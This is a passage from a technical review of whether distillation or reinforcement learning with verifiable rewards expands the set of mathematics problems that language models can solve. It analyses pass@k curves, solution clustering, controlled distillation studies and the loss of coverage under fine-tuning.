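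Yang found a different cause in competition mathematics. Between 2% and 3% of the problems that the base models solved fell to zero successes after RLVR, and these accounted for the entire deficit at large k. More than 99% of the responses to these problems ended normally with a readable answer, usually the same wrong one. The trained model still failed most of them when it started from up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning. Telling a formatting failure from a repeated wrong answer therefore requires reading the responses.

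### Interpreting the shape of the curves

A visible crossing between two pass@k curves may be noise. To test for this, Yang used a bootstrap that keeps each problem's whole curve together and drew a band that should contain the true difference between the curves at every k simultaneously. A crossing counts only if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k. Of nine public RLVR models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after Yang corrected for testing several models.

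The token limit can also change whether the curves cross. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its starting model, DeepSeek's 1.5B student, on the same 1,000 problems. The curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed at 16,000 without statistical support, and crossed at 32,000 with statistical support. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 30.6% of the starting model's responses and 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, which hid the starting model's advantage at large k. In a test of distillation, the student usually writes the longer responses, so a tight limit could instead create a false crossing.

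A widening gap can also be misleading, because any lead grows with k while success rates are small. In the earlier example of a student that learned only to format its answers, the lead grew from 4 points at k = 1 to 49 at k = 64, which looks like expansion, but it almost vanished at k = 512.

| Shape | What it suggests | Innocent explanation to exclude | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The curves meet | Mostly sharpening | The test leaves the base almost nothing to gain, or gains and losses cancel | Count the gained and lost problems, and the unsolved ones that the teacher can solve |
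| The curves cross | Lower success rates on some hard problems | Noise, lucky guesses by the base, or a token limit that cuts off the student | Draw a band for the whole difference curve, raise the limit and resample the lost problems from both models |
| The gap persists | Expansion, at least up to the largest k | The base fails on format or length, or the student trained on the test problems | Try other prompts on the base, read the student's reasoning and repeat the test on newer problems |
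| The gap widens | Gains on problems that the base rarely or never solves | k is too small for the base to catch up | Draw more samples until the base's curve levels off |

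## The first comparisons of public distilled models with their bases

### One student that stayed ahead

DeepSeek released its distilled models and named their bases in January 2025, so anyone could sample from both. Yue and colleagues did so in a paper that April. They drew pass@k curves for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three models trained from it: DeepSeek's 7B distilled model, the RLVR model Oat-Zero and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The distilled model's curve lay above the base model's at every k they plotted. They call the gap consistent and significant but report no statistical test. They don't discuss the instruction-tuned model's curve.

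A large lead on single attempts does not guarantee a lead at large sample sizes. In a separate test on AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues compared Oat-Zero and DAPO-Qwen-32B with their bases. The RLVR models led by nearly 30 points on single attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples grew.

Yue and colleagues published the distillation result as a graph with no table of values, and they did not state the benchmark or the largest k in the text. According to an unsigned online summary of the paper, the benchmark is Minerva, a set of 272 university-level questions in science and mathematics. The distillation curves probably end at k = 128, because Yue and colleagues use that value elsewhere in the paper to compare a 32B model with its RLVR version on Minerva.

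Each problem changes the Minerva score by only 0.4 points, far less than on AIME. Yue and colleagues also note in their conference slides that Minerva's answers have complex forms, which makes lucky guesses less likely. But the problems date from 2022, so DeepSeek could have used some of them as prompts for its teacher.

If the curves end at k = 128, the gap is weak evidence about very rare successes. A problem the base model solves on 0.5% of attempts would go unsolved 53% of the time at k = 128 but less than 1% of the time at k = 1,024, so part of the student's lead could disappear with more samples.

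### From a higher curve to new reasoning patterns

Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation introduces new reasoning patterns learned from the teacher, which let the student exceed the limits of its base. In their slides, they go a little further and credit "new knowledge and reasoning patterns". They measured the share of problems solved within k attempts, which could rise because the student had learned facts, a habit of checking its work, a way of using more tokens, or a solution method that its base never uses. The curve would look the same in each case, so separating knowledge from reasoning habits takes a different experiment, such as the control that Kim and colleagues added when they repeated the comparison at 1.5B.

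For RLVR, Yue and colleagues did examine the responses themselves. They used perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text on average per token. For a response of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | the problem and all earlier tokens)).

Yue and colleagues took two AIME 2024 problems, sampled 16 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from an RLVR model trained from it, and calculated the perplexity of every response under Qwen2.5-7B. A text has a perplexity of 2 under a model that gives each of its tokens a probability of one half. The RLVR model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, which means the base model was already likely to write them.

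The paper does not report the perplexity of the distilled student's solutions under the base model, so its only evidence that the student's reasoning patterns are new is the pass@k curve. Measuring perplexity would help but would not settle the question, because a trace full of expressions of doubt and self-correction might be improbable under Qwen2.5-Math-7B even if the base model could readily produce every mathematical step. It would be fairer to rewrite the student's solutions in the base model's style before measuring their perplexity.

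Yue and colleagues also didn't list the problems that the student solved, although they did for two RLVR models, so readers can't separate the student's gains from any losses.

### How far one comparison reaches

In their introduction, Yue and colleagues write that distilled models "often" have a wider reasoning scope than their bases, but their own evidence for this is a single model distilled from a single teacher. Their case against RLVR is much broader, covering Qwen and Llama models of several sizes, six training algorithms, and problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The slides add Mistral's near-frontier model, Magistral Medium. The conclusion about RLVR therefore deserves more confidence than the one about distillation.

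The two training methods also used very different amounts of data. DeepSeek's training set contains about 2.4 billion tokens of worked mathematics. Oat-Zero's developers used about 8,000 problems from the MATH training set. The model could attempt each problem many times, but a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt. The comparison therefore shows only what the two finished models can do, not how RLVR would have done with DeepSeek's problems or distillation with Oat-Zero's.

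Some evidence suggests that distillation doesn't need so much data to beat RLVR on ordinary scores. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on 920 DeepSeek-R1 responses, one for each AIME problem set between 1983 and 2023. The student outscored leading RLVR models with the same base on several competitions, including AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, whose problems are too recent to be in the training set. This makes the quantity of data a less likely explanation for distillation's advantage. But sharpening can also raise scores, so the result doesn't show that 920 traces are enough to raise coverage.

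### Three sizes and three competitions

Matsutani and colleagues made a broader comparison later in 2025. At each of three sizes, they sampled a base model, an RLVR model, one of DeepSeek's students, and a version of that student that another developer had trained further with RLVR.

| Size | Base model | After RLVR | After distillation | After distillation, then RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Oat-Zero, 1.5B | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | ProRL |
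| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero, 7B | DeepSeek's 7B student | AceReason-Nemotron-7B |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | SimpleRL-Zoo, 14B | DeepSeek's 14B student | AceReason-Nemotron-14B |

Each model was sampled 256 times per problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The models included Llama-3.1-8B, an RLVR model trained from it and DeepSeek's 8B student.

Like Yue and colleagues, they published the pass@k curves as graphs. They report large performance gaps between the RLVR models and the distilled models, whether or not the distilled models had further RLVR. The curves end at k = 256, which is also the number of samples, so their right-hand ends are noisy.

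The curves converged most clearly on AMC23. Matsutani and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with AceReason-Nemotron-1.1-7B, whose developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning traces and then applied RLVR. As k grew, the base model reached about the same pass@k as AceReason. Matsutani and colleagues attribute this to saturation, since the test has only 40 problems and the base model can solve most of them with enough attempts. The convergence is therefore weak evidence against the idea that the training let the model solve new problems. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of distillation, because AceReason's developers did not release the checkpoint from before RLVR.

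RLVR after distillation did not always help. AceReason-Nemotron-14B performed no better than DeepSeek's 14B student on AIME 2025 or AMC23, and Matsutani and colleagues suspect that the RLVR training did not succeed on those kinds of problems.

### Counting distinct solutions

Matsutani and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether training changes the variety of a model's solutions. For each problem, they separated the 256 responses into correct and incorrect ones, then grouped similar responses within each set into clusters. They counted each cluster as one distinct solution path.

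They measured similarity with chrF, a score that machine-translation researchers use to compare a translation with a reference. It breaks both texts into short overlapping runs of characters. Precision, P, is the share of the first text's runs that also occur in the second. Recall, R, is the share of the second text's runs that also occur in the first. The score is

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R).

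The score uses β = 2, which gives recall more weight than precision, so the result depends on which text comes first. Matsutani and colleagues therefore scored each pair in both directions and took the average. The clustering algorithm starts with every response in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters with the highest average similarity. It stops when every pair of clusters has an average similarity below 60 out of 100.

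Distillation increased the number of correct clusters at all three sizes but left many incorrect clusters in place. RLVR sharply reduced the number of incorrect clusters, whether it started from a base model or a student. In the Qwen models, it usually reduced the number of correct clusters too. Matsutani and colleagues infer that distillation teaches solution strategies that the base model lacked. They also take these results as a reason for the common practice of distilling first and then applying RLVR, since distillation adds correct paths and RLVR removes incorrect ones.

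The increase doesn't seem to depend on the size or variety of DeepSeek's training set, which contains several responses to many of its problems. When Matsutani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on s1K-1.1, which has 1,000 problems with one reasoning trace each, the number of correct clusters still rose. Unequal token limits can't fully explain the increase either, because the 14B base model and its student had the same limit.

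### Why clusters can multiply without new strategies

A model that solves a problem more often has more correct responses to sort into clusters, so it can show more solution paths without having learned any new ones. Suppose a problem has ten equally common solution paths. A base model with five correct responses among its 256 samples will show about 4.1 of the paths on average. A student that uses the same ten paths but has 20 correct responses will show about 8.8.

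The Llama results suggest that this happens in practice. Llama-3.1-8B had more correct clusters after RLVR, even though it had no teacher to learn from. The reasoning that Matsutani and colleagues apply to distillation would imply that RLVR taught Llama new strategies. A simpler explanation is that the base model solved so few of these problems that almost any rise in its success rate would add clusters.

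The Qwen results show that the number of clusters depends on more than the number of correct responses. RLVR made those models succeed more often, yet they produced fewer correct clusters because their responses grew more alike. The distilled students also kept a wide range of incorrect clusters, even though a higher success rate leaves fewer incorrect responses among the 256. Their texts vary more than those of the RLVR models, but it is uncertain whether the variation is in the mathematics or in the writing.

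The length of the responses makes this harder to judge. Distillation lengthened them considerably, and chrF gives low scores to pairs of texts with very different lengths. If one response repeats another word for word and then continues until it is four times as long, the score is at most 0.29 in one direction and 0.63 in the other. The average is then at most 0.46, below the threshold of 0.60. No pair can reach the threshold if one response is more than about 2.6 times as long as the other. A student whose correct solutions to one problem range from 3,000 to 12,000 tokens could therefore fill several clusters with a single method, depending on how much checking each solution includes. Length can also cause different methods to be grouped together, since two long English texts share most of their short character sequences whatever they are about.

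Matsutani and colleagues found the same pattern with other similarity thresholds and with BLEU, which compares runs of words instead of characters. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one setting. But BLEU also compares wording, so it has the same difficulty recognising one method written in two ways.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. Their solution, rarefaction, would work here. The experimenter would draw the same number of correct responses at random from each model, count the clusters, and average over many draws. To reduce the effect of length, the experimenter could first cut each response down to its essential steps. Readers who don't know which model wrote a solution could then judge whether two clusters use different methods.

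Even a confirmed new strategy would not necessarily expand the set of problems a model can solve. If the base model solves a problem by algebra and its student can solve it by algebra or geometry, the student has gained a cluster of correct solutions, but on a problem that the base model could already solve. The most relevant count would therefore include only problems that the base model never solved.

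### Comparing individual steps

Matsutani and colleagues also split each response into sentences, converted every sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and sorted the sentences from all four models into 2,000 groups. They then represented each response as a path from group to group.

For each model, they ranked the groups of sentences by how often they appeared in its responses. The frequency fell roughly exponentially with rank. RLVR made this decline about 2.5 times as steep, so a few kinds of sentence dominated. Distillation reduced the rate of decline to about a third of the base model's, so the responses were spread over many more kinds. The student and its base also differed much more in which groups appeared than the RLVR model and its base did.

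This is better evidence of a change in content than the comparison of characters, because sentences with similar meanings can fall into the same group even when their wording differs. It still doesn't isolate mathematical strategy. One of the published groups consists of remarks such as "Wow, this is getting messy", which came from DeepSeek's 14B student and the AceReason model trained from it. A student could make such remarks constantly and still solve the problem in the same way as its base. Longer responses also contain more sentences, so they will include more of the rare groups. The results held when Matsutani and colleagues changed the number of groups, the distance measure and the model that represents the sentences, but none of these changes equalised the number of sentences.

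### Programming problems and newer students

Neither study published a pass@k curve comparing a distilled student with its base on programming problems, where tests make it harder to pass by guessing. Matsutani and colleagues sampled the four 7B models on HumanEval but reported clusters and steps rather than coverage. They drew 128 samples per problem instead of 256 and raised the similarity threshold to 70. Distillation again increased the number of correct clusters, and RLVR again reduced the number of incorrect ones, though the same doubts about length and success rate apply.

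All the public students in both studies were also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the studies can't show whether another teacher would produce the same gap. Among newer students, the Qwen3 models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested solved more than half of the problems their bases had failed, but Qwen3's training data may have included those problems. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for differences between the training sets used for distillation and RLVR, a limit that applies to every comparison of this kind between finished models.

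## A controlled comparison: new knowledge or new reasoning habits

Kim and colleagues tried to find out whether DeepSeek's student had a higher pass@k curve because of its teacher's reasoning patterns or because of mathematical knowledge that its base model lacked. They trained a second student only on questions that the base model could already answer, so that it could learn the teacher's way of reasoning but, in their view, no new knowledge.

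### Two students of one base

Both students started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. One was DeepSeek's 1.5B student, trained on 800,000 responses. Kim and colleagues thought these responses very likely contained mathematics missing from the base model's training.

The researchers trained the other student, the restricted one, themselves. They sampled 256 responses from the base to each of the 7,500 questions in the MATH training set and dropped every question the base never answered correctly. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen, then wrote eight solutions to each remaining question. The researchers randomly picked up to four correct solutions per question and fine-tuned the base on them. The student had much to learn from this teacher, whose pass@64 on AIME 2025 was 76.7%, well above the base's 56.7% at k = 256.

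DeepSeek's student scored above the base at every k. On AIME 2025 it reached 70.0% at k = 256, while the base reached only 56.7% at k = 512. The restricted student's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its lead over the base shrank as k grew, until the base overtook it. The same happened on AIME 2025. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation raises coverage only when it introduces new knowledge, and that reasoning patterns alone raise accuracy but not coverage.

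They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, whose pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 43.3%, and the restricted student's curve again converged with the base model's. They also plotted a second distilled 3B model but did not name it. DeepSeek released no student of that size, so the replication supports the finding about restricted training more strongly than the contrast with DeepSeek's data.

### How strong the evidence is

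DeepSeek's student solved 21 problems on AIME 2025, against 17 for the other model. At best, it gained four problems and lost none, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)^4 = 0.125 in an exact two-sided paired test. If it gained five and lost one, p rises to 0.22. The AIME 2025 scores alone therefore can't establish that DeepSeek's student has higher coverage. It probably does, because Yue and colleagues and Matsutani and colleagues found gaps in the same direction with other sizes and tests.

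The movement tables for MATH500 provide better evidence that the two students differ.

| Base's successes in 256 attempts | Change after training | DeepSeek's student | Restricted student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (18 problems) | Fell to zero | 2 | 7 |
| 5 to 16 (34 problems) | Fell to a lower group | 0 | 10 |

Some of these falls are due to luck. If the base had solved equal numbers of the 18 hardest problems once, twice, three times and four times, a second batch of base samples would miss two or three of them. DeepSeek's student did no worse than that, and seven losses would be unusual. But if the base had solved most of the 18 only once, a second batch would miss six or seven. A fresh batch of base samples would have shown how many losses to expect from luck alone, but Kim and colleagues don't report one.

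The 34 problems in the next group are more informative. Ten of them fell to a lower group for the restricted student, and none did for DeepSeek's student. If such falls were equally likely for both students, the probability that all ten would come from the same student is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. The students therefore differ on problems that are hard for the base model, at least under the sampling settings used, although a lower success rate doesn't mean that a student can no longer solve a problem.

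The RLVR model in the same study lost three of the 18 hardest problems, and Kim and colleagues explain such losses by the way GRPO learns. If all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, that problem has no influence on the update, so the easier problems determine how the model changes. This can't explain what happened to the restricted student, because in supervised fine-tuning, a question that the base model answered once in 256 attempts can supply four correct solutions, as many as an easy question.

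### Training on correct answers from different models

Kim and colleagues trained the 1.5B base on correct answers from either itself or an RLVR model, and this test also helps to show what the restricted student could have learned. They repeated it with the 3B base and with the RLVR models themselves. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on MATH500.

| Model | Trained on answers from | 1.5B | 3B |
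|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No further training | 62.6% | 54.9% |
| Base | Itself | 63.4% | 58.7% |
| Base | The RLVR model | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| RLVR model | No further training | 74.8% | 63.6% |
| RLVR model | Itself | 74.4% | 64.4% |

The 3B base, like the 1.5B base, learned more from the RLVR model's answers than from its own. The RLVR models' solutions were no longer than the bases' and contained fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which people often take as signs of careful reasoning. The RLVR models had no wider coverage than their bases. This is a fairly clear example of one model learning better habits from another without any sign of new knowledge, but the researchers did not report the student's pass@k curve.

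The same table casts doubt on whether the restricted student learned its teacher's habits well enough to show how much they help. Its teacher, QwQ-32B, was much stronger than the 1.5B RLVR model, yet it brought the base to only 68%, compared with 74.2% for the RLVR model's answers. Response length may be the reason. QwQ-32B writes long traces, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B can't handle texts longer than 4,096 tokens. Kim and colleagues allowed training sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, but they list no response limit for sampling. If the restricted student often failed to finish its responses, it would have suffered most on hard problems, which usually need the longest responses.

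### What else differed between the students

The two students differ in much more than whether their training questions were new to the base.

| | DeepSeek's student | Restricted student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
| Training responses | About 800,000 | At most about 29,000 |
| Questions | 395,285 mathematical samples, plus other subjects | The MATH training set |
| Base's earlier success | Not considered | At least once in 256 attempts |
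| Sampling temperature and top-p | 0.6 and 0.95 | 0.9 and 1.0 |
| Prompt | DeepSeek's template | The question alone |

The filter that defines the experiment also had little effect. The base model solved 97.2% of the MATH training questions at least once, so filtering removed only about 210 of the 7,500. A student trained on the whole set would probably have had almost the same curve. In effect, the experiment compares a moderate amount of data from one collection with a very large, varied amount from another teacher. New knowledge may explain the difference in coverage, but so may harder questions, more varied solutions or more training.

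The sampling settings are a smaller concern. A lower temperature usually reduces coverage at large k, so it probably didn't give DeepSeek's student its lead. But a temperature of 0.9 may have hurt the restricted student's performance if its long responses became incoherent.

### What counts as new knowledge

A question counted as known if the base model answered it correctly even once in 256 attempts, and that answer may have been a guess. Even when the base model reasoned soundly, the teacher's solution can contain something new. Suppose a question asks how many five-digit numbers contain at least one 7. The base model might count the numbers with one 7, two 7s and so on, and occasionally get through all the cases without a mistake. The teacher might subtract the numbers with no 7 from the total, which gives 90,000 − 8 × 9^4 = 37,512. The base model could already answer the question, but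 the student has learned a method that may let it solve problems with too many cases to work through.

Such a method could count as mathematical knowledge or as a reasoning pattern, and much of the dispute depends on which label is used. Yue and colleagues credited reasoning patterns in their paper and also credited knowledge in their slides. Kim and colleagues' conclusion is true by definition if knowledge means anything that lets a student solve new problems. The claim can be tested if knowledge means facts, such as theorems and formulas, but they did not identify any fact that DeepSeek's student had learned and its base model lacked.

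One could look for such facts by giving the base model a one-line statement of the theorem needed for each problem that only DeepSeek's student solves. If the base model then succeeds, it probably lacked that fact, but if it still fails, the student must have learned something else.

A student's text may well come from both sources. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces the sentences that distilled students write and finds some that the student learned directly from its teacher and others that it could already write but that became more likely after training. Not all of the sentences in this second group helped the student reach correct answers.

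### Learning from faulty traces

If distillation worked mainly by giving student models accurate knowledge, errors in the traces should greatly reduce the students' accuracy. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested this by damaging traces in different ways. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and measured single-attempt accuracy on four mathematics tests.

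| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the base) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Training on traces with wrong answers kept two-thirds of the gain, and training on traces with 70% of their digits corrupted kept more than half. Shuffling the steps eliminated the gain, even though the traces still contained every fact. The order of the steps and the logical connections between them therefore matter a great deal for accuracy. The experiment doesn't fully rule out new knowledge as a cause, because a trace with corrupted digits can still name the right theorem or demonstrate a useful method.

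Li and colleagues also compared one attempt by a fine-tuned model with many attempts by its base, counting a problem as solved if any of the base's attempts was correct. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, one attempt by the fine-tuned model matched between 2 and 16 attempts by the base. Models that did poorly even with several attempts, such as Llama-3.1-8B, also gained little from training. Both findings fit sharpening and agree with the restricted student's result. But Li and colleagues did not sample the fine-tuned models repeatedly, so they can't say whether coverage rose too.

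In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained four models on either correct or incorrect traces from Qwen3-4B, then gave them 16 attempts per problem and averaged the results over five mathematics tests. Correct traces raised pass@16 by 7 to 12 points, and traces that all ended in a wrong answer raised it by 6 to 11. Many of the wrong traces contained only a local slip in otherwise sensible reasoning, as the researchers acknowledge, so the models could still learn sound methods from them.

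Another result from the same experiment is more direct evidence against the knowledge explanation. Standard fine-tuning minimises −log p for each token of the teacher's text, where p is the probability that the student gives the token. Yu and colleagues also tried minimising −p, which trains the student less strongly on tokens to which it gives a low probability. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy was 42.8% under the standard loss and 44.1% under the alternative. Its pass@16 was 69.6% under the standard loss but 62.5% under the alternative, about the same as the 62.8% it had before training. Both runs used the same correct traces, so differences in the knowledge they contained can't explain the result. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar gap of 7 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed none. At least at k = 16, the training loss can therefore matter as much as the content of the traces.

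### Coverage after about 1,000 traces

The amount of data could also explain the lead of DeepSeek's student, though larger models can gain a lot from very few traces. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each on 1,000 R1 traces from a different area of mathematics. They tested these students on AIME 2024, after sorting its problems into four tiers by how well public models did on them. On the ten medium problems, the base model averaged 13.8%, while the students averaged between 87.5% and 92.9%, whether they had trained on geometry, inequalities or logic puzzles. Inequality problems teach few of the facts needed for geometry, so the improvement looks more like a change in reasoning habits than new knowledge.

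Sun and colleagues also counted the problems that public models solved at least once in eight attempts. The base model solved 10 of the 30. LIMO, trained from the same base on about 800 examples, solved about 26, and DeepSeek's 32B student, trained on about 800,000, solved 25. A thousand times as much data made no visible difference to this count, although DeepSeek started from the plain Qwen2.5-32B instead of the instruction-tuned version. In the researchers' own training runs, more data did make success more reliable, raising accuracy from 55.7% with 1,000 traces to 66.7% with 10,000. The students still stayed at or near zero on the four hardest problems.

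Eight attempts are too few to tell expansion from sharpening, since the base model could have solved many of the other 20 problems with a few hundred attempts. The result may also depend on model size. A 32B model has probably learned most of the mathematics that AIME requires and may only need to use it better, whereas a 1.5B model may lack some of that mathematics. If so, Kim and colleagues' conclusion could hold for small models but not for large ones.

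*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* leaves the same uncertainty. Training on its 920 traces raised Qwen2.5-32B's pass@8 on AIME 2025 from 27.9% to 74.7%. The researchers credit flexible reasoning, such as trying another approach or noticing a mistake. When they stopped the student from writing words such as "wait" and "alternatively", its performance dropped but remained comparable, so it had learned more than to use those words. But the student's responses averaged 15,034 tokens and the base model's averaged 1,088, so eight student responses used as many tokens as about 110 base responses. The base model was not tested with 110 attempts.

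### New skills without new facts

An artificial task can separate facts from skills much more cleanly than competition mathematics. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026), the facts are 25 random tables, each giving an output digit for every pair of input digits. No rule connects the entries, so a model has to memorise them. The skill is combining seven table operations in the right order.

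Tang and Yang first taught four models 20 of the tables and the simplest way to combine them, a chain such as ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, in which every step uses the previous result. The models almost always failed on branching calculations such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), where they had to work out two parts separately and then combine them. Tang and Yang then trained copies of these models further to serve as teachers. One kind of teacher learned branching calculations with the same 20 tables, and another learned the five remaining tables but no branching.

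The students learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the responses and the teacher scores each token. With the teacher that had learned branching, students averaged 79.1% on branching patterns absent from both the teacher's training and their own, and their pass@32 was 88.1%. A control group whose teacher had no extra skill averaged 0.7%. The students taught branching solved a new kind of problem using only facts they had already learned. If knowledge means facts, this contradicts the claim that only new knowledge expands what a model can solve. With the teacher that had learned the extra tables, students correctly answered only 13.1% of single-step questions about those tables, and their pass@32 was 15.7%.

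The facts failed to transfer because of the training objective. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL divergence,

Σ P_student × log(P_student / P_teacher),

summed over the possible next tokens. This weights each token by the student's own probability, so a correct digit that the student considers almost impossible hardly affects the sum. Forward KL swaps the two models and weights each token by the teacher's probability, which penalises the student heavily for missing that digit. When Tang and Yang used forward KL on the teacher's own text, which is close to ordinary distillation, accuracy on the new tables reached 54% for Qwen3-4B and 93% for Gemma-2-2B. Ordinary distillation can therefore pass on facts as well as skills, and DeepSeek's student may have learned both.

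Countdown puzzles also require hardly any facts beyond arithmetic. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), training a model on solutions written by a second model gave the best results at k = 8 and k = 32, while training it on its own correct solutions gave better results at k = 1. The researchers attribute the gain at larger k to newly solvable puzzles. The second model must have supplied mostly a better way of searching, though 32 attempts are too few to show that the first model could not have found the same solutions.

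### An experiment that would separate the factors

Two of these studies each vary one of the factors that Kim and colleagues changed together. Sun and colleagues varied the amount of data from a single teacher. Yu and colleagues kept the amount roughly constant and varied whether the base model could already solve the problems. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 444 problems and Qwen3-14B-Base on 643, with many traces for each problem. Each model had already solved its problems at least seven times out of eight. Average accuracy rose about as much as it did with 3,000 randomly chosen problems. Solving a problem seven times out of eight is a far stricter test of what a model already knows than solving it once in 256 attempts. The published comparison covers only average accuracy, so a next step that takes little compute would be to draw about 1,000 samples per problem from these students and their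 base models.

A fuller experiment would cross both factors using one teacher. The base model should support long responses, as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B do. The experimenter would choose 2,000 questions that the base solves on at least 5% of attempts, which excludes most lucky guesses, and another 2,000 that it fails on all 1,024 attempts but the teacher can solve. MATH would not supply enough unsolved questions, so the experimenter would need a harder dataset. For each set of questions, one student would train on a single correct trace per question (2,000 in total) and another on 16 traces per question (32,000 in total). Repeating the smaller sets of traces 16 times would give all four students the same number of training examples.

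| If coverage depends on | Students whose coverage should rise |
|---|---|
| New knowledge | Both students trained on unsolved questions |
| Reasoning habits | All four, by similar amounts |
| The amount of data | Both students trained on 32,000 traces |
| New knowledge and plenty of data together | Only the student trained on 32,000 traces for unsolved questions |

Unsolved questions tend to have longer solutions and may come from different topics, so the experimenter should match the two sets on topic and trace length as closely as possible. Training two more students would help separate the effect of new methods from the effect of new reasoning habits. One would train on the solvable questions, using only traces whose method appears in at least one of the base model's own correct solutions. The other would train on short, textbook-style solutions to the unsolved questions, which contain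 the mathematics but not the teacher's habit of exploring and checking.

The test also needs many more problems than AIME has. If two students differ on 45 problems, with one solving 30 of these and the other solving 15, the paired test gives a p-value of about 0.04, so a difference of this size would be barely detectable. Several hundred problems, with at least three training runs for each kind of student, would be a reasonable minimum. If none of the students gained coverage, 32,000 traces might be too few, and the experimenter would have to repeat the larger runs with closer to the amount of data DeepSeek used.

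## When distillation leaves coverage unchanged or shrinks it

Kim and colleagues' restricted student gained accuracy on single attempts but fell behind its base model at large k. Other researchers have seen the same pattern after supervised fine-tuning and after on-policy distillation. Their studies differ in how far coverage fell, the baseline it fell from, and whether the models learned from long reasoning traces.

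### Longer fine-tuning and fewer kinds of solution

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, for ten passes over 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems with short solutions. They saved checkpoints and drew 100 responses to each test problem. On GSM8K, pass@1 kept rising as training continued, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell.

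Late in training, Gemma's responses became more alike. It gave fewer different answers to each problem, used fewer different sequences of arithmetic operations, and wrote texts with more similar meanings. Because it was settling on one solution per problem, further attempts mostly repeated that solution, whether it was right or wrong, and success rates on individual problems moved towards 0 or 1.

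Suppose a model solves each of two problems on half of its attempts, which gives a pass@1 of 0.50 and a pass@8 of 0.996. If further training moves the success rates to 0.95 and 0.15, pass@1 rises to 0.55 but pass@8 falls to 0.86. Dang and colleagues describe this trade-off with an upper limit that holds for k of 2 or more:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(1 − m)² + v]^(k/2),

where m is the mean success rate over the problems and v is its variance. A higher mean raises the limit and a higher variance lowers it. The limit is loose (0.98 in the example, where the true value is 0.86), so a rise in variance doesn't prove that pass@k must fall.

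Dang and colleagues recovered most of the lost coverage by averaging the weights of a late checkpoint with those of the checkpoint saved after one pass through the training data. The merged model kept the late checkpoint's gain in pass@1 and had a higher pass@k. Sampling the late checkpoint at a higher temperature also raised pass@k at large k, but by less, and it lowered pass@1.

These results compare late checkpoints with earlier ones from the same run. Pass@k can fall far from its peak and still be higher than it was before fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that too much fine-tuning can reduce coverage from an earlier level, but not that the model ended with less coverage than its base model.

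### Choices that the training data do not explain

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trace the loss to unexplained choices in the training solutions. A written solution usually shows the approach that worked, but not why the writer chose it over the alternatives. A model trained on such solutions can't learn a general rule for choosing an approach, so it may learn to choose based on irrelevant details of the problem's wording.

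Nguyen and colleagues tested this with an artificial task. Each problem lists equations such as m = n + 12 and asks for the value of one variable, the target. Two chains of equations start from the same variable, but only one reaches the target. A "forward" solution begins at the starting variable, so its first step must pick the right chain before anything in the solution shows which one that is. A "reverse" solution begins at the target and substitutes backwards, so it never has to choose between chains. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, for 16 passes over 6,400 problems.

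With reverse solutions, both models soon reached a nearly perfect pass@k and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 rose steadily, but pass@k at larger k rose and then fell. The models had come to assign very high probability to their first step, whether it was right or wrong. Reordering the equations, which leaves the problem unchanged, could make them pick the other chain.

This kind of confidence makes repeated attempts less useful. A model that picks a chain at random succeeds half the time and will almost certainly solve any problem within 32 attempts. Suppose another model picks the right chain 99% of the time on 60% of the problems and the wrong chain 99% of the time on the rest. Its pass@1 is higher, at about 0.60, but its pass@32 is only 0.71.

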